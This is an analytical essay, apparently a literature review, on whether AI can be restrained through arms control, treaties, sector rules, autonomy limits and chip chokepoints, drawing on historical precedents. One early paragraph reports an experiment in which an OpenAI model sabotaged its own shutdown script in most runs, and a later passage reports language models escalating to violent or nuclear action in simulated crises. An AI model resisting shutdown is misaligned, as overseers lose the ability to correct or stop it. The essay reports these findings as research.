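Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that even if the great powers signed an agreement, only the law-abiding side would keep it. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the article's middle section, which contains their case against verification.

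They think China favours AI arms control for two reasons. First, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced it in China. Second, China is behind, so it gains from anything that slows the leader.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical evidence is the Treaty of Versailles and arms control with the Soviet Union. The other parties to Versailles knew that Germany was breaking its terms, but they lacked the will to enforce them and were slow to rearm even after Hitler came to power. The Soviet Union often violated its agreements, while American institutions made it impossible for Washington to cheat. A side that cheated could also keep studying a weapon after the honest side had stopped. Moscow's secret biological weapons programme, which Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss, is a good example.

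Versailles fits less well because the victors imposed it on a defeated country that wanted to escape it, whereas MIRI and Miotti propose a bargain between two powers that both fear the result of a race. The treaty also failed after the violations had come to light, so it is evidence about enforcement and does not support the further claim that inspectors could never detect cheating on AI. Law-abiding states can also leave treaties, as the United States did when it withdrew from the missile-defence treaty.

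Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to unilaterally deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools and cloud access, while developing AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West will keep control of these inputs for five to ten years, and admit that enforcement is imperfect. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to them through cloud services. The proposal is in some tension with their case against treaties, because controls that kept enough chips out of China to hold it back for years would also make it harder for China to cheat on a limit.

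Their proposal also assumes that the main danger is China getting ahead. Yet they report an experiment in which an OpenAI model that had not been told to allow shutdown sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important". Miotti has a similar concern, and winning a race against China would not address it.

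## The view that precedents favour limits on particular capabilities, autonomy and uses

People who favour narrower limits agree with the critics that rival powers are unlikely to give up AI as a whole, because it is too useful and too widely available. But governments have sometimes put one weapon off limits while keeping the technology behind it, and this group thinks they could do the same with parts of AI.

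### Why some arms control holds

The fullest historical case is Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They survey attempts at arms control from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. They count an attempt, whether a tacit understanding or a ratified treaty, as a success only if it restrained what states did.

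In their account, a limit needs to be both feasible and desirable to states. In judging desirability, each government weighs a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to stability or the political order. Military value counts most. For example, nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states keep them because they offer a decisive advantage.

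Feasibility is whether a limit that states want can last. Everyone has to know what the limit forbids, armed forces have to be able to comply with it, and each side needs some way to see what the other is doing. It also helps if only a few states have to agree. In wartime, states comply mostly because they fear retaliation, and it matters little whether the limit is legally binding.

European states banned poison gas projectiles in 1899, but in 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters at Ypres and argued that canisters were not projectiles. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the war. It killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. By 1939 governments knew that gas was horrible and would not win a war, which made a limit on its use desirable.

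The limit was also feasible. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited all use of gas in war, so states could not argue that gas released from canisters was allowed. Leaders could keep their stocks in central stores, out of the hands of junior officers, and any attack would be obvious to its victims. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War, yet none used it against the others in any significant way. Japan did use gas against China, which could not retaliate with gas.

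Governments also tried to spare cities from bombing, but failed. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany promptly bombed Warsaw, on the grounds that the rules protected only undefended cities, but it showed far more restraint towards Britain, which could hit back. The limit was hard to keep because both sides could still bomb factories, ports and railways under it. These stood in or near cities, and bomber crews could not aim well enough to hit only them. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and each government believed it was merely retaliating.

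Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who can barely communicate need a focal point, a line so simple that each can guess the other will choose it. "No gas" was such a line, but "some gas" would not have been, and neither was a rule to bomb some targets and spare others.

The precedents complicate the case for narrow limits, because they favour banning something narrow outright over writing a long list of permitted and forbidden uses. Complete bans on one weapon have mostly held, while rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others tended to collapse in war. Complicated treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did better, but they had only two main parties and applied in peacetime.

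Governments held back from using gas but kept making it, and Germany developed new nerve agents during the war. Their restraint is encouraging for anyone who worries about how armies will use AI, but much less so for someone like Miotti, who thinks the danger begins when a superintelligence exists.

A ban on all military AI would fail the test of clarity, because much military AI does routine work, such as predicting when a vehicle will need maintenance, and it is hard to say which of these jobs a ban should cover. Scharre and Lamberth compare such a ban to states promising in the late nineteenth century not to industrialise. But states did restrict particular products of industrial chemistry, and they conclude that while a total ban on military AI is probably infeasible, limits may be possible on specific uses, such as autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and uses that affect nuclear stability.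 For weapons that are still developing, they recommend banning an intended effect, as the treaty on blinding lasers does, because technical details soon go out of date.

There is already some evidence of how horrible particular uses of AI could be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later experiment with twelve newer models gave similar results. Military leaders might respond to these findings by keeping such models out of crisis decisions or by buying better ones.

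### Rules for each sector

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, think weapons treaties are the wrong starting point for governing AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they object to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them.

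Like the critics Hatz cites, they stress that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They also expect control over advanced chips to be incomplete and temporary, which would leave an AI cartel with little to withhold. Finally, they argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, while a state with a slightly worse AI model is only slightly worse off, so there is no single threshold to guard.

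Proponents of this view would rather upgrade the institutions that already govern product safety, bank lending and weapons testing. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. All three manage technologies or activities that many people have access to, without trying to restrict that access to a few.

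Regulating AI by sector would suit most of what it does today. A medical regulator knows what a misdiagnosis is and can set a standard for a diagnostic model without settling what counts as AI. Sector rules can also be strict. The American drug regulator, for example, keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. But sector rules mostly apply once somebody wants to use a system, and no medical or aviation regulator would be responsible for a general model still in training. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence ambiguous and unproven, though they grant that it could give its creator a lasting lead. If superintelligence is a real prospect, somebody also has to decide which systems companies may build.

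### Where a narrower line might run

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would draw that line at systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing those tasks well). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that plays Go is highly capable, but only at Go. A system that only answers questions may be general and capable, but it does little by itself. Aguirre would let companies build all of these as "Tool AI" and forbid systems that match or exceed top human experts on all three properties.

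Aguirre's quickest means of enforcement is liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would be responsible for any harm it caused, even if no one could prove carelessness, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that the company could guarantee control of it. Aguirre points out that the law already imposes strict liability for transporting explosives and radioactive waste. However, this is a precedent for making a dangerous activity more expensive, not for ending it, since companies still transport explosives.

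He thinks prohibitions need crisp definitions and that people will never agree on exactly when a system has become too general or too autonomous. To prevent superintelligence, he therefore adds hard caps on compute instead of relying on liability. The caps start at 10²⁷ FLOP for the total compute behind any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. They would stop the largest models whatever their purpose, so his plan combines a narrow limit with something close to a general halt on models of that size.

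*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two of their colleagues at Hugging Face, covers only autonomy. It sorts systems into five levels according to how much of a program the AI model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
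| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Which functions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, industry surveys and earlier research to assess how rising autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. They found that more autonomous agents are more helpful but pose greater risks to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the highest level, the agent writes and runs its own code, which can open security holes the developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from allowing this. Their finding is a structured judgement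 about the literature, and they did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

The rule "no fully autonomous agents" is harder to apply than "no gas", though it sounds almost as simple. The table places any model that writes and runs new code at the top level, but elsewhere the paper says that the code must go beyond constraints set in advance. Ordinary coding assistants already meet the first definition, while perhaps nothing meets the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Governments would have to settle on a definition before they could ban such agents.

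Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want developers to build powerful AI that does not pursue goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a second component that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could help human scientists or act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

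Keeping such a system passive takes care, because its predictions can change the world. An election forecast, for example, may alter how people vote. The designers would therefore train the system on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world. They could also ask it to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no influence. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more compute, because more compute should bring it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. As of 2025, the proposal was still a research plan.

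Emery-Xu and colleagues' survey suggests that restraint is easier when a substitute exists, and Scientist AI is an attempt to provide one. It might satisfy a laboratory looking for new drugs, but it would appeal less to a company that wants AI to do its employees' work, or to an army that wants to act faster than its enemy. Bengio and his co-authors also hope it will help researchers build superintelligence more safely, so they are not proposing to forgo superintelligence permanently.

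### The difficulty with general models

The main objection to narrow limits is that a general model has the forbidden abilities as well as the permitted ones. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. In sample code from Mitchell and colleagues, a short loop in which the model's output determines the next step and whether to continue is enough to turn the model into a multi-step agent.

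Supporters of narrow limits can reply that the loop is separate from the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. The same model can draft letters in one product and operate a company's computers in another, so a rule can cover the tools and permissions each product gives it. Poison gas is a helpful precedent because governments restrained its use in war without closing the chemical industry that produced chlorine.

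This works while the model stays on its owner's servers. Once the weights are public, anyone can add the loop, and Aguirre thinks regulators should assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. The reply also suits autonomy better than dangerous knowledge, because a model with no permissions can still explain how to carry out an attack. Aguirre suggests building the limit into the model, either by training it to plan poorly or by making it avoid questions about what to do. Training it to plan poorly would also make it less useful for much legitimate work.

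Checking compliance is harder for AI than it was for gas. Scharre and Lamberth note that a missile with sophisticated software may look the same as one without it, and that a state could update the software after the inspectors left. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent test and conclude that arms control is not yet ready for the most advanced models.

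Even if inspectors could check compliance with a limit, states would have to want it. An ability to break into an enemy's networks is dangerous for the same reason that it is valuable, so governments may agree most readily to limits that require them to give up the least. Aguirre offers the precedent that no military has raised an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though it is probably possible. But he says that militaries chose not to, without anyone having to stop them, and he admits that the record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they strongly want "isn't great".

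## Whether anything as valuable as AI has been given up

Giving up a technology is weak evidence of restraint unless its owner wanted it. Governments seldom leave a record of how much they wanted a weapon they renounced, but the United States did for biological weapons. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would do only defensive research.

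### Why biological weapons looked dispensable

Less than a month earlier, the staff of the National Security Council had written a top-secret summary of the options. They described biological agents as highly toxic but unpredictable and hard to confine to a target. Retaliating with them would achieve nothing, they argued, because the attack would first have to be detected and the counterattack would then take time to infect people. In an all-out nuclear war, biological agents would probably be redundant. The staff found that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility", and every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability.

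Officials were less willing to give up two other weapons discussed in the same summary. Nerve gas works fast enough for a battlefield, and the Defense Department wanted to keep chemical weapons for retaliation and continue research on new types. American troops in Vietnam were using tear gas to kill the enemy with fewer losses of their own, so the staff set out ways to ratify the Geneva Protocol and still use tear gas. The officials offered to give up less when a weapon was more useful. Three weapons are a small sample, but the same officials considered all of them in the same year, so usefulness is a likely explanation.

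*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes the official reasoning. Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale, and the reviewer finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to mislead poorer countries into thinking them useless, because those countries might otherwise have acquired a cheap rival to the nuclear bomb. If so, the weapons worked, but a country with hydrogen bombs could do without them and stood to gain if others did too. On either account, Nixon's 1969 renunciation doesn't show that a great power would give up a weapon it needed. The 1972 convention doesn't show this either, since it had no inspections.

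### Nuclear power

AI Impacts looked for cases where restraint cost more. A table in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values nuclear power at $1–10 billion a year for some of the countries that resisted it, solar geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and faster Covid vaccine trials at $1–10 trillion in total. Heninger's calculations behind these ranges are rough.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) supposes that, under different rules, American nuclear reactors could produce electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. A fifth of American generation is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so moving that share from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year. It would also avoid roughly $30 billion a year in climate damage and 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. The range in the table is well below these sums and fits Germany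 better. Closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, but Germany gained $0.2 billion from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents.

The American figure depends heavily on what the reactors would have replaced. Heninger finds that replacing natural gas would have saved almost nothing directly, and American utilities mostly turned to gas. Its share of generation rose from 24% to 40% between 2010 and 2022, while coal's fell from 45% to 20%.

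It is also doubtful that reactors could have been built cheaply. The Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance* describes an earlier generation of designs whose promoters promised they could be built within 48 months at $1,500–2,000 per kilowatt. The American and British governments believed them and launched large programmes. Yet the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took about ten years to build.

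Much of nuclear power's benefit is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. So although the country may have given up tens of billions of dollars a year, the companies that could have built reactors gave up much less.

Restraint over nuclear power has lasted for decades but is now weakening in some countries. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. But in 2025 President Trump ordered the American regulator to license new reactors faster, and Italy's government wants to bring back nuclear power, which the country has not produced since 1990.

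### Solar geoengineering

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would put fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In a companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. Indirect costs, such as lower solar power output and perhaps poorer harvests, might add up to $100 billion. The $1–10 trillion is the climate damage the whole world would avoid.

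No single actor would get more than a small share of the benefit of geoengineering. Heninger estimates a large country's net gain at about $10 billion a year, based on what such countries already spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10–25 billion a year in profit, so they could perhaps afford geoengineering, but they might face a backlash and lose important markets.

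Most of the trillions also lie in the future, so nobody has given them up yet, and some people doubt they exist. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, argues that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies, and questions even research into geoengineering.

AI Impacts attributes the restraint more to scientists than to governments. A taboo kept researchers to one or two papers a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke it. By 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. Most climate scientists remained opposed, however, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments. Neither of the two outdoor experiments attempted after 2010 went ahead, and large countries seem unwilling to deploy something that nobody has tested.

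This restraint is weakening too. A start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. The British research agency ARIA now funds work on how to govern the technology, including some by a co-author of *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young). The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) found that European Union policy was still mixed. But no country is known to have begun cooling the planet.

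### Covid challenge trials

In a challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such a trial would have taken two months in 2020, while the final trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines took four. Heninger takes an outside estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and spreads it over 25 months, so ending the pandemic two months sooner would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion. He multiplies this by four to estimate the worldwide saving at roughly $3–7 trillion.

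The two-month estimate is optimistic. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but he also writes that preparation takes at least eight months. If they had started in January 2020, a two-month trial would have ended in November at the earliest, which is when the ordinary trials finished.

Even if the two months were real, a vaccine maker would have earned only billions in extra profit. Tabarrok (2024) argues more generally that the vaccine industry could not recoup what its investments were worth to the wider economy. The companies also could not make the decision alone, because ethics boards had to approve the trials, and people blame a board when a trial goes wrong but seldom credit it when one goes well.

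The boards also had real risks to consider. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, traces three major efforts to set up such studies and writes that the danger to healthy volunteers was not low. The one trial that AI Impacts counts ran after regulators had approved several vaccines. The emergency is now over, and boards have approved challenge trials for dozens of other diseases, including malaria and cholera, so people gave up speed in one pandemic but not the method itself.

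AI Impacts's biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. The temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Turning down that much money is still enough to refute the claim that people never refuse a profitable technology.

### Two bans with a substitute

AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a plausible case but has not investigated them. These ozone-destroying chemicals were cheap, stable and widely used, including in refrigerators and spray cans. But chemical companies could develop replacements. In 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the largest producer, DuPont, announced that it would stop making CFCs. It could sell the replacements instead, so the ban did not end its business. Every country has since joined the treaty, and CFC production has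 almost stopped. AI companies have no comparable replacement to sell unless narrower systems, such as Aguirre's Tool AI, turn out to be nearly as profitable.

Civil supersonic flight over land was worth less than AI. The United States banned it in 1973 because of the sonic boom, and Concorde mostly flew across the Atlantic. Passengers between New York and Los Angeles lost a few hours, but ordinary jets were so much cheaper to run that few airlines had reason to fight the ban. It lasted half a century and was easy to keep while supersonic aircraft were loud and uneconomic. In June 2025, after an American company reported breaking the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban.

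### Weapons that somebody wanted

The 1972 limit on missile defences is a harder test than the renunciation of germ warfare, because the American government was already paying for the weapon. The Nixon administration had decided to deploy Safeguard, a modified missile-defence system, a decision covered in the State Department's documentary history of the period. Three years later, Nixon signed a treaty that banned nationwide defences and allowed each side two local sites, which a later protocol cut to one.

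Emery-Xu and colleagues think that missile defences like Safeguard made no strategic difference. Nixon was evidently less sure of this in 1969, but Congress later came to the same view. It voted to close the only Safeguard base almost as soon as the base was working, and the Army shut it in 1976.

Most of the value of a missile shield came from the other side not having one. A superpower with a shield might dare to strike first, because it could survive whatever its enemy had left to fire back. Each government therefore gained when the other gave up its shield, and both avoided the cost of building more missiles to get through. Nuclear missiles also gave each side another way to deter an attack. The United States found the bargain less attractive once it worried more about countries with only a few missiles, and it withdrew in 2002. In January 2025 Trump ordered a nationwide shield, so none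 of this restraint remains on the American side.

Reagan and Gorbachev came close to giving up much more at Reykjavik in 1986, where they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the meeting as a sign that leaders take verified limits seriously. But the talks broke down because Reagan would not confine missile defence research to the laboratory, even though the defence was unproven and he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. A year later, the two countries agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Those missiles were useful, but submarines and aircraft could reach many of the same targets, and the treaty ended in 2019.

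South Africa is the best counterexample to the claim that nobody gives up a powerful weapon without a substitute. It secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, although no great power had promised to protect it. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so it needed the bombs less. It was also only a regional power, so its case does not contradict the pattern Emery-Xu and colleagues found among great powers.

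### What AI is worth

Companies already make more money from AI than anybody made from geoengineering or missile shields. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's sales were running at nearly $70 billion a year (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters had reported that Anthropic's were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Both figures are unaudited, come from unnamed sources, and scale up a short period's sales to a full year.

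Nvidia, a listed company that makes AI chips, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). This quarterly figure is unaudited, unlike Nvidia's annual accounts.

Investment has grown just as fast. In 2023 AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at about $100 billion. For 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending, 77% more than the year before, though some of that will pay for things other than AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026).

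The benefits to customers are less clear. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, which relies on unaudited self-reports, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Future AI could be worth far more. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who later helped found Mechanize, asked whether AI that could replace human workers would make the world economy grow by roughly 30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does now.

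They argue mainly that an economy can build more machines but not more workers. If software could do people's jobs, a company could invest its profits in more software workers, whose output would pay for still more. Some of these workers would do research, and the resulting improvements in technology would speed up the loop.

A second calculation assumes that AI takes over 90% of tasks and people keep the remaining fraction, *f* = 0.1. The tasks depend on each other, so the human ones limit total output. The number ρ measures how strongly they do so, and output rises by a factor of *f* to the power (1 − ρ)/ρ. With ρ = −1, a moderate value, that is 0.1⁻², or a hundredfold. One factor of ten arises because people move from the automated tasks into the remaining tenth, which gets ten times as much labour. The other arises because the automated tasks no longer slow anything down.

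Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the hundredfold figure treats AI's work on automated tasks as practically unlimited. If AI added only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold. They also note that the increase might take so long that annual growth stayed ordinary. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%.

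They think regulation is unlikely to prevent such growth, though they don't rule it out. They expect controls on AI to slow it without stopping it, as arms control has done with the spread of nuclear weapons, because AI offers a comparable military advantage and much more money.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the historical evidence is thin, because hardly any technology has ever raised output tenfold. The closest candidates are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Britain failed to stop those machines from spreading abroad, which Mechanize also cites, but it never tried to do without them itself, so its failure doesn't show whether a country could forgo them. Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast therefore depends mostly on their reading of the incentives. It is more cautious than *The future of AI is already written*, the essay they wrote with Barnett two years later.

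### Who would lose what

A year of 30% growth would add more than $30 trillion to a world economy of over $100 trillion. That gain is at least three times the highest estimate for geoengineering. But the total is weak evidence of whether anyone would agree to stop, because the people who decide wouldn't receive all of it. They also have to consider what they would lose if they stopped and their rivals carried on.

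| Case and actor | Total value to the world | Value the actor could capture | Extra loss if rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering, a large country | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year | None, because the cooling reaches everyone |
| Covid challenge trials, a vaccine maker | $3–7 trillion, once | Billions of dollars | Some sales to a faster competitor |
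| Nationwide missile defence, a superpower | Little, and possibly less than nothing | Some protection | Perhaps its ability to retaliate |
| Advanced AI, a leading company | Over $30 trillion in the first year of explosive growth | Its share of the new business | Much of the business it already has |

Two companies can illustrate the last row. If Anthropic alone stopped training new models, OpenAI's next model would soon be better, and Anthropic's customers could switch. Anthropic would risk losing much of its reported $65 billion a year, along with any growth. If both companies stopped and nobody else overtook them, neither could lure the other's customers with a better model. Each would keep roughly the business it had and lose only the growth.

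So an agreement that covered every serious competitor would greatly reduce what each would lose by stopping, as the 1972 treaty did for the superpowers. The reduction could be even larger for governments, because a government that stopped alone would risk its security as well as its tax revenue. But the world as a whole would lose the most under such an agreement, because nobody would build the technology.

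An agreement also wouldn't prevent the losses in the second column. Shareholders have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and they would lose money even if every competitor stopped at once. But projects can still be cancelled after money has been spent on them. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred nuclear reactors they had ordered, including some that were partly built.

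### Counting the harm

Supporters of a halt can reply that these figures leave out the danger. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies restraint that was for the sake of other people. A laboratory that expected advanced AI to kill everyone, including its own staff, would be acting in its own interest by stopping.

How much difference this makes depends on the size of the risk. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and a 1% chance of losing them all costs $34 trillion, slightly more than the country produces in a year. But if the American economy did grow by 30% a year, the total extra output would pass $34 trillion during the third year. If the risk were 10%, the extra output would take about seven years to match the expected loss.

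So on the most optimistic view of growth, the gamble still becomes worth taking when the harm is counted, but later. The assumptions behind this calculation favor the gamble, since they give no weight to later generations and treat an extra dollar as worth as much to rich people as to poor ones. With ordinary growth, even a 1% risk would look far too high to accept.

Whoever decides must also bear the harm or answer for it. A company that caused a catastrophe could lose only what it owned, a tiny part of $3,400 trillion. The ethics boards for the challenge trials suggest a remedy, because they had no share in the profits and expected to be blamed. AI Impacts thinks similar boards are worth considering for AI. Such boards may also be able to resist political pressure, as the US Food and Drug Administration and Pfizer did when they faced pressure to have a vaccine approved before the 2020 election.

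Such boards would have to work everywhere, however, if one reckless developer could endanger the whole world. Restraint over nuclear power could be useful without being universal, because two plants are about twice as dangerous as one. Italy's restraint therefore had some benefit for Italians even though France generated 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

### Keeping the AI that exists

A halt would not require anyone to give up the AI they already use. American nuclear policy is a fair precedent, because the United States almost stopped building reactors but kept the old ones, which still supply about a fifth of its electricity. Germany and Italy, by contrast, closed working plants. Keeping current models while halting new ones might also suit AI customers, because most companies in McKinsey's survey have yet to see any effect on profit and could spend years learning to use the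 models properly.

This means a halt would sacrifice much less, but it would still forgo the growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, which would require AI well beyond today's. Nuclear restraint lasted partly because reactor builders learn by building, so once construction slowed, reactors stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them. If AI companies kept selling their current models, by contrast, they would go on earning money and learning how to run them more cheaply, and the next model would become more tempting every year.

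## Whether AI has a physical input that can be controlled

The temptation to build a technology matters less if those who feel it cannot get the necessary materials. A government without highly enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build a nuclear bomb, however good its physicists are. These materials are a chokepoint, an input so indispensable, scarce and traceable that whoever controls it controls the technology. Many proposals for restraining AI assume that advanced chips could be another.

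### Fissile material and the spread of the bomb

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by a slight difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the highly radioactive spent fuel. An ordinary power station can run without reprocessing or bomb-grade uranium, as Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), so a country that wants either invites questions.

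The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts these materials in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. People often mistake it for the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

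Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors check them often enough that a significant quantity of material cannot disappear unnoticed between visits. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month (IAEA 2026). In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

Exporters provide a second barrier. In 1974 supplier states drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began the same year, set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports, and its members wrote them into their laws.

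Nuclear weapons spread far less than governments had feared, as Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. He relied on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought eight more countries might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, South Africa built its bombs later, and the other four never built any. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, well below even Kennedy's lower figure.

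The controls explain only part of this restraint. Supplier controls began in 1974, after McNamara's deadline had passed. Robichaud thinks most countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, helped by American or Soviet protection, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm against acquiring it. About two dozen countries still keep some ability to build one as a hedge. Controlling the materials made pursuing a bomb slower, more expensive and riskier, which gave the other pressures time to take effect.

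Nuclear controls did not stop every determined government. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the non-proliferation treaty, and A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, ran a smuggling network that supplied other countries. North Korea secretly extracted plutonium and later tested a weapon. Inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's covert nuclear programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded with a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, but it binds only the states that accept it, and about 140 have done so far.

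Iran is the current test of controlling a physical input. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that in June 2025 the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, about ten significant quantities, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the inspectors withdrew, and Iran suspended cooperation. In mid-November 2026, the inspectors still could not say where the uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors can measure material very precisely, but only while the state lets them in. Even so, other governments knew at once what material they could no longer locate, and roughly how much.

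### Chips compared with uranium

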